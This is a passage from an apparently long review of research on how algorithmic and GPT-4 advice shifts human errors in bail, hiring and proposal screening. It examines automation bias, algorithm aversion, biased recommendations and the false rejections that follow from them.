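The court can observe everything on the right-hand side, because correct acceptances are released people who stayed out of trouble. If advice reduces them by four in every hundred cases, it must have added four false rejections. (The published article omits the minus sign at this step, but the theorem that follows includes it.)

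The change in false acceptances is directly visible, so researchers can weigh the two errors against each other. If a false rejection does ℓ times as much harm as a false acceptance, advice changes total harm per case by

[FA(with advice) − FA(without)] − ℓ × [CA(with advice) − CA(without)]

If the firm had randomised its advice and got the results in the table, the change per hundred applicants would be −6 + 4ℓ. The advice would be worth having only if a false rejection did less than 1.5 times as much harm as a false acceptance. D'Amour shows that the same quantity can be calculated from two figures that many organisations already track: the share of all cases that they accept, and the share of all cases that they accept and that then go wrong.

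Randomisation does not reveal S, so the number of false rejections remains unknown with and without advice. Researchers therefore cannot calculate d′ or c, which require separate error rates for suitable and unsuitable people. In the firm's case, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.53 if 40 applicants were suitable each year, but fell from 2.45 to 2.21 if only 30 were. The same visible results could mean that the recruiter became better or worse at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. Researchers can be sure that this ability improved only when both types of error fall.

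The trial also cannot show exactly how well the algorithm would do alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues report in their 2024 draft that the judge decided 943 cases without advice and imposed cash bail in 89 where the tool would have recommended release. Nobody knows how those 89 people would have behaved if the judge had released them. If all of them would have offended, the judge was right every time and the tool was wrong, and if none would have, the reverse is true. The difference between the judge's error rate and the tool's could therefore lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Including the cases decided with advice narrows the range but does not eliminate it.

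The method also assumes that advice affects outcomes only through the decision. This could fail if a judge told arrestees what the tool had recommended and that changed how they behaved. The assumption is harder to defend in hiring, where a manager might supervise an employee more closely because the software had recommended against hiring them.

Advice in one case must not affect decisions in others. To make this more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse only first arrests. A recruiter who learned from the algorithm what to look for would also apply the lesson to applicants without advice, which would make the advice look less influential than it is. And if applicants from both groups compete for the same five posts, hiring one leaves fewer posts for the others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) criticises most studies of how judges respond to advice for treating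 a judge's tendency to follow it as fixed. If that tendency changes with experience, a trial's result may not last.

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by what the arrestee would do if released without cash bail. They acknowledge that the right decision may also depend on what would happen with bail. If someone pays the bail, goes free and commits a crime, the decision to require bail counts as a correct rejection, even though it did not prevent the crime.

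### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, so the people a lenient judge releases provide information about the people a strict judge detains.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 9 of them offend. Anywhere from none to all of the 10 detained defendants would have offended if released, so the total for all 100 would be between 9 and 19. A strict judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 50, of whom 4 offend. Between 5 and 15 of the 50 the strict judge detained would therefore have offended, which means between 35 and 45 were false rejections. Based on the strict judge's records alone, the number of false rejections could be anywhere from 0 to 50.

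Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, turn such ranges into single estimates. They relate each judge's release rate to the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extend the pattern to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. For the two judges above, misconduct is 8% at a release rate of 50% and 10% at 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 10.5% at 100%, which implies that the strict judge made about 43 or 44 false rejections.

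Angelova and colleagues use 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw scores and a recommendation from a points-based risk tool. They released 83% of defendants, so the researchers did not have to extrapolate the line far. Angelova and colleagues repeat the calculation for defendants below each of many risk-score cut-offs to estimate how much misconduct would follow if the algorithm alone decided whom to release. They then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. This separates a judge's skill at ranking defendants by risk from the judge's release threshold, because a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but releases fewer will come out as equally accurate. Without the random assignment of judges, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

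Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made an earlier comparison of this kind in 2018, using bail decisions in New York City. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, notes that they had to assume all judges weighed the errors alike and had the same private information, because they pooled the judges' decisions. Rambachan tests each judge separately. He proves that no pattern of decisions can be shown to be mistaken if a judge may care about any characteristic of a defendant, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, so researchers have to limit both.

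These limits make some mistakes detectable. In the example above, at most 15 of the strict judge's 50 detainees, or 30%, would have offended if released. If all hundred defendants in that example had short criminal records, and the same judge also released some defendants with long records, 40% of whom offended, then the judge could have reduced offending by releasing more defendants with short records and fewer with long ones. If criminal record matters to the judge only as a sign of risk, neither private information nor a view about how much worse one error is than the other could justify these decisions.

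The main weakness of Angelova and colleagues' estimates is the extrapolation. If the last few defendants whom even lenient judges detain are much more dangerous than the rest, a straight line will understate the risk and overstate false rejections. The estimates also depend on a judge's leniency not affecting how released people behave, for instance through the conditions attached to release.

Few employers could use the method well. They seldom assign applicants to recruiters at random, and even a lenient recruiter may hire only 10 applicants in 100. If one of the ten does badly, anywhere from 1 to 91 of the 100 applicants could be unsuitable.

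### Letting rejected candidates through

An employer can interview some candidates regardless of what the screener thinks of them. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports a hiring trial that did this for software engineers whom an algorithm favoured. If screeners record their own decisions first, the interviews show which of these candidates they would have wrongly rejected.

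Interviewing rejected applicants whom the algorithm recommends can reveal mistakes only among those applicants. A screener might reject 800 applicants, of whom the algorithm recommends 100, and 30 of those might receive job offers after an interview. The firm has found 30 apparent false rejections but knows nothing about the other 700 applicants. If the screener and the algorithm both underrate people with career breaks, the firm won't discover the mistakes they share. Interviewing a random sample of all rejected applicants would let the firm estimate how many such mistakes there are, but many of those interviews would be with unpromising candidates. Courts could hardly release a random sample of defendants whom judges consider dangerous.

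Interviewers should not know how each candidate was selected for interview, and even then a job offer reflects only their opinion. Later performance is a better benchmark, but it takes longer to observe and can also mislead. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) examines the gap between the outcomes people care about and the proxies organisations record. In Rambachan's hiring example, one measure of productivity is how long an employee stays. By that measure, an excellent engineer who leaves early for a better offer would look like a wrongful acceptance.

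### Expert panels and artificial tasks

A panel of experts can assess every candidate, including the rejected ones, so no labels are missing. A field experiment on innovation proposals at MIT Solve used this benchmark. But the experts also judge candidates before anyone knows how the candidates will turn out, so the researcher measures agreement with experts, which may differ considerably from eventual success.

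Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals would succeed if funded, and that a panel endorses 14 of these and 16 of the 80 that would fail. A screener who accepted exactly the 20 successes would agree with the panel on only 78 proposals. A researcher who judged screeners by the panel's decisions would count 6 false acceptances and 16 false rejections. A screener who copied the panel would get a perfect score, although 16 of the 30 accepted proposals would fail.

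Agreement can also rise without any improvement in the decisions. If an algorithm has learned from the past choices of similar experts, people who follow it will agree with the panel more often and will share the panel's biases. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that people who document medical datasets state how the labels were produced and highlight those that depend on individual discretion. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explores whether consistent expert judgments can help train algorithms when outcomes are missing. Its simulations include experts who share a bias, whose agreement is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

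Expert agreement is a more suitable benchmark when the question is whether an application meets written criteria, because no later event would answer that question better. Even then, the experts should judge before seeing the algorithm's recommendation, because it may otherwise influence the benchmark as well as the decisions.

Researchers can avoid missing outcomes by giving people a task with known answers. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid showed each of 400 online participants 50 short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, the commercial risk score that ProPublica examined. When researchers know every answer, they can count both kinds of error and calculate d′ and c.

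Participants in such a study have no career at stake, so the experiment may miss any shift in the threshold caused by fear of blame. A short description also leaves out most of what an interviewer or a judge might notice in person. A task built from real records can include only cases with observed outcomes, so a hiring task based on a firm's past employees leaves out everyone the firm rejected. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing candidates, but then they have to decide what makes a candidate suitable, and a recruiter who disagrees for a sound reason will appear wrong.

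### Why an override is not proof of error

A simpler approach is to treat the algorithm's recommendation as the right answer and count every override as a mistake. This is valid only if the decision-maker has no useful information that the algorithm lacks.

An algorithm might recommend rejecting 100 applicants, 60 of whom are unsuitable. After phoning their former employers, a manager hires 20 of the applicants, and 5 do badly. Counting every override as a mistake would give 20 mistakes, even though the manager found 15 suitable people whom the algorithm would have rejected. Even hiring the other 5 was not necessarily a bad decision, because a 25% risk of a bad hire is worth taking when wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally serious.

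Overrides that reject someone leave no outcome to check. Angelova and colleagues report that judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. Because the tool recommended release far more often, in slightly more than half of all overrides the judge detained someone the tool had recommended releasing. They estimate that a tenth of judges outperform the algorithm when they override it, which suggests that some overrides draw on useful private information.

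A manager may also agree with the algorithm about the risk but decide differently, because the two weigh the errors differently or because the manager has other goals. An algorithm that predicts individual productivity might recommend a strong programmer to a team that already has five and needs a tester. If the manager rejects the programmer, a benchmark based on individual productivity would count this as a false rejection, even if the team is better off.

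## Controlled experiments on how people use advice about candidates

People can misuse an algorithm's advice by following it when it is wrong and their own judgment would have led to a better decision, which psychologists call automation bias. They can also ignore advice that is more accurate than they are, which is called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used that term in 2015 for people who avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but many researchers now apply it to any underuse of good advice.

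In two of the experiments below, one by Dell'Acqua and one on racially biased advice, participants chose job candidates. The rest used photographs of faces, blurred pictures or invented tissue samples. Those experiments help explain why people follow or ignore advice, but they are weaker evidence about hiring.

### Recruiters with a better or worse algorithm

Dell'Acqua tested the prediction that recruiters pay less attention when their algorithm is better. The participants were 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelance platform, and each decided which of 44 applicants for a software engineering job to interview. They had to judge mathematical ability alone, could invite as many applicants as they liked, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The CVs described real people who had taken a maths test in an OECD survey of adult skills, so accuracy was measured against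 the applicants' test scores.

Recruiters were randomly assigned to get no advice, advice from an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, advice from one that was right about 85% of the time, or the correct answers presented as an algorithm's advice. They knew how accurate their advice was. The two imperfect algorithms were prediction models that software engineers had built for a study published in 2020, before recruiters had tools based on large language models. Recruiters practised on 12 CVs with feedback. The results cover the other 32 CVs and exclude the 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

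| | No advice | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per CV | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

(The accuracy and time figures for recruiters with advice add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average without advice.)

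Dell'Acqua concludes that the better algorithm led to worse decisions because recruiters "fell asleep at the wheel", but the evidence for this is mixed. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point between the two algorithms, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference in the confidence-weighted score is clearer but still borderline (p is 0.05 to 0.06). That score rewards recruiters for being confident when they are right, so the weaker algorithm may have improved their sense of when to be confident more than their choice of applicants.

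The time spent on each CV also gives no evidence that recruiters put in less effort when they had advice. Those with the 85% algorithm spent about as long on each CV as recruiters without advice, while those with the 75% algorithm spent ten seconds longer. The weaker algorithm seems to have made people look harder. The number of sections they opened in each CV did not differ significantly between the groups.

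Of every 100 recommendations from the better algorithm, 85 were right. Recruiters followed 74 of the 100 and made 74 correct decisions, so they must have followed about 67 of the right recommendations and 7 of the wrong ones. The algorithm was right in about 18 of the 26 cases where they overrode it. Recruiters who followed every recommendation would have been right 85% of the time, so their main problem looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias. Even recruiters who were given the correct answers, and knew that this advice was right more than 99% of the time, overrode 15% of it.

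The same calculation gives a strange result for the 75% algorithm. Recruiters would have had to override about 24 of its 25 wrong recommendations while following only 52 of its 75 right ones. People who were right 72% of the time on their own seem unlikely to have spotted 95% of an algorithm's mistakes. Dell'Acqua's statistical adjustments for differences between recruiters might explain part of this, but the figures for this group deserve some caution.

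Dell'Acqua attributes most of the weaker algorithm's benefit to recruiters who described themselves as experienced, 72% of the sample. Compared with similar recruiters without advice, experienced recruiters with the 75% algorithm made 3.1 percentage points more correct decisions, and inexperienced ones made 0.4 points more. When recruiters were given the correct answers, the gains were 10.9 points for the experienced and 16.8 for the inexperienced. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters think more independently, which helps when advice is poor and hurts when it is excellent. This is plausible, but the standard errors are large enough that both differences between experienced and inexperienced recruiters could be due to chance.

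Dell'Acqua reports only overall accuracy, so we cannot tell whether recruiters made more false rejections or more false acceptances. The figures for following advice also combine "interview" and "do not interview" recommendations. The original data could answer this, because Dell'Acqua knew every applicant's score and no quota kept recruiters from becoming stricter or more lenient.

### Racially biased advice

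Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied what happens when an AI favours candidates of one race. They recruited 528 members of the American public online. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. These four had similar qualifications, according to ratings by a separate group. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served as an attention check.

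Participants made one choice without advice and then three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, mildly biased or severely biased. Severely biased advice recommended candidates from only one group. To set the level of mild bias, the researchers had three language models from 2023 and 2024 rank CVs and measured how often the models favoured white candidates. The researchers also tested the reverse of each bias. Newer hiring tools may have different biases, but the experiment mainly measures how people respond to a given bias.

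Participants reproduced mild bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. For high-status jobs, such as computer systems analyst, participants without advice chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. When mildly biased advice favoured white candidates 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. When it favoured them only 26% of the time, participants did so 25% of the time. With severe bias towards white candidates, participants favoured them 90% of the time, and with severe bias against them, 9%. Results for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, were similar.

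There were four qualified candidates for three places, so anyone who chose only qualified people still had to reject one. The advice could not change the number of false rejections in these cases, but it could change who suffered them:

| Advice for high-status jobs | Chance that a qualified white candidate is rejected | Chance that a qualified non-white candidate is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
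| Mild bias towards white candidates | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 5% | 45% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 45% | 5% |

An employer that checked only how its new employees performed would notice nothing wrong, because everyone selected was qualified. The study provides little evidence about false acceptances, because the researchers excluded the 15% of original scenarios in which participants picked the unqualified candidate.

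When the number of places is not fixed, a biased algorithm can reduce false rejections overall while increasing them for one group. Suppose two groups each contain 100 suitable applicants, and a recruiter working alone wrongly rejects 30 from each. An algorithm would wrongly reject 10 from the first group and 40 from the second. If the recruiter follows the algorithm in 80% of cases, chosen at random, and decides alone in the rest, false rejections fall to 14 in the first group but rise to 38 in the second. The total falls from 60 to 52, so even an employer that could count all its false rejections would miss the harm unless it counted them by group.

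An important limitation of the experiment is that when four candidates are equally good, following the AI doesn't lower the quality of the selection, so a participant may reasonably use its advice to break a tie. People might resist the same bias if following the AI meant rejecting a clearly better candidate. Participants also had no reason to expect bias, because Wilson and colleagues had told them that the study was about whether AI made similar choices to people and saved time.

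Some participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it before choosing candidates were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high- and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, therefore overstates the result when it describes it as a 13% drop in bias. The estimate also covers choices made with every kind of advice, and with none, so it does not show that the test made people less willing to follow a biased AI.

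Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice familiar biases more easily.

### How advice changes a first opinion

To measure how much a recommendation changes someone's mind, researchers have to know what the person thought beforehand. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their answer. The predictions came from a 2018 image model that was right 76% of the time overall, 83% for people over 21 and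 70% for those under 21.

From these rates, Bayes' rule gives the answer that participants should have reached if their first estimates were well founded and unrelated to the AI's mistakes:

| First estimate that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average revised estimate | Estimate by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
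| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

Participants seem to have changed their opinions too much when they were sure and too little when they were unsure. But many were overconfident. Their first opinions were right only 62% of the time, so those who said they were almost certain often had good reason to reconsider.

A large change of opinion may still leave the decision unchanged. Suppose recruiters respond in the same way, and one thinks an applicant has a 2.5% chance of being suitable. An "accept" recommendation raises this estimate to 32%, but a recruiter who requires at least 50% still rejects the applicant. The much smaller rise from 45% to 53% changes the decision. These figures are averages, so the 32% may combine a few people who changed their minds completely with many who did not change theirs at all.

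People often ignored advice that agreed with their first opinion. On average, participants did not revise their estimates if they already put the chance that someone was over 21 above 62% and the AI's advice was "over 21", or below 31% and the advice was "under 21". If recruiters with thresholds far from 50% did the same, strict ones would make avoidable false rejections and lenient ones would make avoidable false acceptances. For example, a strict recruiter who requires an 80% chance of suitability might put an applicant at 65%. An equally informative "accept" should raise that to 84%, but a recruiter who ignores it rejects the applicant. A lenient recruiter who accepts anyone with at least a 20% chance might start at 30%. A "reject" should lower that to 9%, but a recruiter who ignores it accepts the applicant.

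In every round, half of Kovach and colleagues' participants saw the AI's true accuracy rates, both overall and for each age group. They revised their estimates in much the same way as the other participants. Both groups later underestimated how often the AI had been right, with average answers of 68% among those who saw the rates and 67% among the others.

### Misjudging one's own accuracy

Whether to follow advice depends on how good one's own judgment is, which people often misjudge. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) used the same faces and image model with 732 participants, but showed the AI's answer as a probability. Before they received any help, 79.5% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

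Advice raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, from a baseline of 65.5%. People who were poor at the task and knew it gained most, nearly ten points, and people who were good at it but misjudged their own ability gained least. Overconfident people were too ready to ignore the AI, so they lost more than less confident participants when it was right, while underconfident people lost more when it was wrong. Caplin and colleagues call following wrong advice a Type I error and ignoring right advice a Type II error, but neither corresponds to false acceptance or false rejection.

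Even with help, 68% of participants did worse than they would have done by copying the AI every time. Other studies have found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. According to a later reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, people working with AI did not on average outperform the better of the two working alone. Most of those experiments predate current AI systems, and the comparison measures overall performance, not the balance between wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections.

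The reanalysis also found tentative evidence that combinations did better when people learned whether their decisions had been right. Dell'Acqua's recruiters received such feedback during practice, whichever decision they made. Real recruiters usually get feedback only on the people they hire, so they discover wrong "accept" recommendations but few wrong "reject" ones. They might therefore learn to distrust "accept" more, even if the algorithm is equally reliable on both.

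### Not wanting to be seen relying on AI

People may also ignore advice they know is good because they worry about how following it looks. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 to identify objects in blurred pictures. They gave a first answer, saw the suggestion of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and could then keep their answer or switch to the AI's. An HR specialist scored the workers, and higher scores improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched.

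Workers switched in 30.5% of cases in private and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy was also lower when the specialist could see, falling from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though they knew the specialist was supposed to judge them only on how accurate they would be in the second job. Telling workers that the specialist already knew their good record did not help. In a companion paper, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) found that people used advice less even when other people's opinions of them had no effect on their pay.

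In Almog's model, this changes how confident workers must be to keep their own answer. If the AI is right with probability κ, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever their own confidence is below κ. If switching also hurts their reputation, and they weigh that harm the same as a loss of λ in accuracy, they switch only when their confidence is below κ − λ. With κ = 0.85 and λ = 0.10, a worker who is 80% sure keeps their own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

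Workers most feared appearing to lack confidence in their own judgment. Their fears were justified, at least when other workers judged them. When Almog asked some workers to rate others and paid the raters only for accuracy, the raters marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI suggestions than for one wrong answer.

This pressure works against the fear of blame that makes managers follow advice more in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Which is stronger may depend on what an organisation monitors. If it investigates only bad hires made against the algorithm's recommendation, managers have reason to follow a recommendation to reject. If it reports how often each manager agrees with the algorithm, they have reason to override it sometimes, and the safest way is to turn down a recommended applicant, because nobody would see whether that applicant would have done well. Both pressures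 could therefore increase false rejections, though Almog's picture task cannot test this.

### Why neither tendency predicts which error will grow

Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion is in itself a tendency to accept or reject. The error that results depends on what the advice was:

| | Following wrong advice | Ignoring right advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm says "reject"** | False rejection | False acceptance |
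| **Algorithm says "accept"** | False acceptance | False rejection |

Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and a recruiter working alone makes 100 false rejections and 100 false acceptances. A strict algorithm would make 120 false rejections and 30 false acceptances. A lenient one would make 30 false rejections and 120 false acceptances. Both are right 85% of the time. If the recruiter follows the algorithm in a random 10% or 90% of cases and otherwise decides alone, the errors are:

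| | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Strict algorithm, followed 10% of the time | 102 | 93 |
| Strict algorithm, followed 90% of the time | 118 | 37 |
| Lenient algorithm, followed 10% of the time | 93 | 102 |
| Lenient algorithm, followed 90% of the time | 37 | 118 |

The recruiter makes more false rejections when relying more on the strict algorithm, and fewer when relying more on the lenient one. But if this recruiter had made 150 false rejections alone, following the strict algorithm would have reduced them. To predict the effect of advice, an employer needs to know how many false acceptances and false rejections its recruiters and the algorithm each make, and whether recruiters override "accept" and "reject" recommendations equally often.

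In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants used an AI's advice to decide whether invented tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. In two of the experiments, with 441 people in all, the AI's mistakes were either all false alarms or all missed cases. Vicente and Matute found no significant difference in how readily people followed the two kinds of mistaken advice. This does not prove that there was no difference, and missing a disease is not the same as wrongly rejecting a job applicant. But if people are about equally willing to follow both kinds of mistake, their own errors will tend to be the same kind as the AI's.

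Warning participants that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to copy its mistakes. In the third experiment, however, warned participants still made more mistakes than those who worked alone. Vicente and Matute also had participants classify 25 more samples after the AI's help ended, and found that people could carry its bias into these decisions. If the same happens in hiring, recruiters who have worked with a strict algorithm may keep rejecting too many applicants after their employer stops using it.

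## A field experiment on screening innovation proposals

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, holds yearly competitions for technology projects with a social purpose. Winners receive $10,000, access to further funding and nine months of support. More than 2,200 teams applied in 2024, and staff usually turn down about half the applicants at a first screening. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested whether advice from GPT-4 changed these screening decisions, and whether adding written reasons to the advice made a difference.

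Unlike the experiments with faces and blurred pictures, this one used real applications, and some participants screen such applications for their job.

### Proposals, screeners and advice

A proposal must meet five criteria to pass Solve's screening. It must be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the challenge, use technology, and be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Solve's screeners regard the prototype, challenge and technology criteria as objective, because they are questions of fact. They regard intelligibility and overall quality as subjective.

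The researchers drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. They asked GPT-4 about each criterion separately and gave it examples of Solve's decisions from the year before. For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote a rationale of about 200 words and then estimated, as a percentage, how likely the proposal was to meet it. A proposal needed at least 75% on every criterion for a "pass" recommendation. Lane and colleagues call this cut-off somewhat arbitrary, but they chose it because Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. The cut-off produced 20 "pass" and 28 "fail" recommendations.

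The 228 participants included 72 experts, of whom 20 were Solve staff and 52 were reviewers or other affiliates. The researchers call the other 156 community screeners. These were 113 business undergraduates on a data analytics course and 43 members of a leadership programme for students from low-income families. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes all 228 as experienced evaluators, but about half were undergraduates on that course.

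Each participant worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, pass-or-fail advice alone, and the same advice with GPT-4's rationales. Everyone could read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. The experiment produced 3,002 decisions, and about 21 people judged each proposal in each condition.

### Stricter decisions, especially on matters of opinion

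Screeners failed proposals 9 percentage points more often with AI than without it. They passed 68% of proposals when working alone, 62% with advice alone and 57% with advice and rationales. The pass rates depended on what GPT-4 had recommended:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed without AI | Passed with advice alone | Passed with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
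| Fail on subjective criteria | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Rationales made a clear difference only when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, where they lowered the pass rate by a further 11.5 percentage points. Experts and community screeners responded in much the same way, except that "pass" advice with rationales influenced community screeners more.

In percentage points, "fail" advice changed more decisions than "pass" advice, but there were also more decisions for it to change. Without AI, screeners already passed 78% of the proposals that GPT-4 would have passed, so "pass" advice could raise that rate by at most 22 points. It raised the rate by 10.4 points, nearly half of the possible change. "Fail" advice on subjective criteria produced 27% of the possible change without a rationale and 42% with one. Without a rationale, therefore, advice to reject was no more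 persuasive than advice to accept. The evidence for asymmetric compliance comes from the rationales, which made screeners follow some "fail" advice more often but added nothing to "pass" advice.

The table also shows that GPT-4 and unaided screeners agreed little on subjective criteria. Unaided screeners passed 76% of the proposals that GPT-4 failed on these criteria and 78% of those it passed. Either GPT-4 had detected weaknesses that people missed, or it was recommending the rejection of many good proposals. Pass rates cannot show which explanation is right, so Lane and colleagues compared the decisions with expert assessments.

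### How the two errors changed

The researchers have presented the results in several versions since 2024. All of them describe the same experiment, so they do not count as replications.

| Version | Following the advice | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 draft | 9 points more rejections with AI; rationales add 12 points on subjective criteria | Advice alone leads to better choices than no AI or rationales |
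| 2025 versions | 19 points more agreement with GPT-4, strongest for rejections | Both kinds of AI help advice beat no AI; rationales add nothing |
| 2026 version | Rationales increase compliance, mainly with rejections | Advice alone improves decisions; rationales do not, and they increase false rejections |

The 19-point figure comes from the August 2025 working paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The conference paper of the same name by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) gives 19% instead. The figure must be in percentage points, because agreement with GPT-4 was 54% without AI, 73% with advice alone and 75% with rationales.

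The versions differ on whether screeners who saw rationales did better than screeners who had no AI, but in every version rationales brought no improvement over advice alone. Screeners with rationales were also the strictest. This suggests that their extra rejections did not fall mainly on weak proposals, which should have raised the average quality of the proposals they passed.

The 2026 abstract, published by the seminar series TECHNIS for a talk by co-author Charles Ayoubi, reports that rationales "substantially" increased false rejections, measured against the judgments of independent experts. It gives no error rates. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the study by the technology company Okoone, reports that the panel had four experts and that rationales also reduced false acceptances.

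The pass rates in the 2024 draft put limits on how large the increase could be. All three conditions used the same proposals, so the number worth advancing was the same in each. If rationales make screeners pass 5 fewer proposals in every 100, then

increase in false rejections + decrease in false acceptances = 5

If false acceptances did not rise, there were at most 5 extra false rejections per 100 decisions. If accuracy did not improve, false rejections rose by at least as much as false acceptances fell, so there were at least 2.5 extra false rejections. Rationales therefore added 2.5 to 5 false rejections per 100 decisions compared with advice alone. If the panel considered half of the proposals worth advancing, screeners with rationales wrongly rejected an extra 5 to 10 of every 100 good ones.

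Advice without rationales may have added some false rejections too. It lowered the pass rate by 6.5 points and improved accuracy, so false rejections could have risen by up to 3.25 per 100 decisions, or fallen.

A stricter threshold would explain the fewer false acceptances, the additional false rejections and the lack of any gain in accuracy. The higher rejection rate is therefore not evidence that evaluators with AI were "more discerning", a description from *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the 2024 draft.

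Rationales could have a larger effect under Solve's normal procedure than they did in the experiment. Two people screen each proposal separately and discuss it only if they disagree, so a proposal that both fail is rejected without discussion. Based on the average rejection rates, two independent screeners would both reject a proposal that GPT-4 failed on subjective criteria about 6% of the time without AI, 19% with advice alone and 31% with rationales. When GPT-4 is wrong, showing both screeners the same argument makes the second screener less likely to catch the mistake.

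How much this matters depends on the stage of selection. A weak proposal that passes the first screening takes some of a reviewer's time, but later judges can still reject it, whereas nobody sees a good proposal again once the screeners have failed it. However, unaided participants passed 68% of proposals, while Solve usually advances only about half. If reviewers' time is limited, Solve may have to reject some good proposals whatever advice its screeners get.

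### Why a written reason might favour rejection

In the 2026 abstract, the researchers attribute the extra false rejections to rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The contrast between objective and subjective criteria supports this explanation. A screener who reads that a project has no prototype can check the application for one, but no passage there can settle whether the project is good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. On that question, the screener has less evidence to weigh against a fluent argument for rejection.

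The timer may have contributed. Five rationales of 200 words would take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and screeners had two and a half minutes for everything. Time per decision did not differ between conditions, but screeners could have spent more of it reading GPT-4's rationales and less reading the proposal. An employer who gives recruiters unlimited time might therefore see a smaller effect.

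According to the 2025 conference paper, people followed the advice more when the narrative was persuasive and when GPT-4's assessments were consistent across the criteria. GPT-4 produced all five assessments from the same application, so a screener who treats them as five separate opinions counts the same evidence more than once.

Another proposed cause is negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. It would explain why a rationale for rejection persuaded people when a rationale for acceptance did not. But it should also have made rationales more effective for objective failures, where they had no detectable effect. Screeners passed 21% of those proposals when they saw rationales and 18% when they did not. If negativity bias contributed, it seems to have done so mainly where people had no facts to check.

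Okoone also reports the idea that rejection is easier to defend because it commits no money and nobody can later link the screener to a failed project. This resembles the fear of blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, with GPT-4's advice as the excuse. But students who took part for course credit had little to fear from a bad choice, and they responded to "fail" advice much as the experts did. Career fears are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

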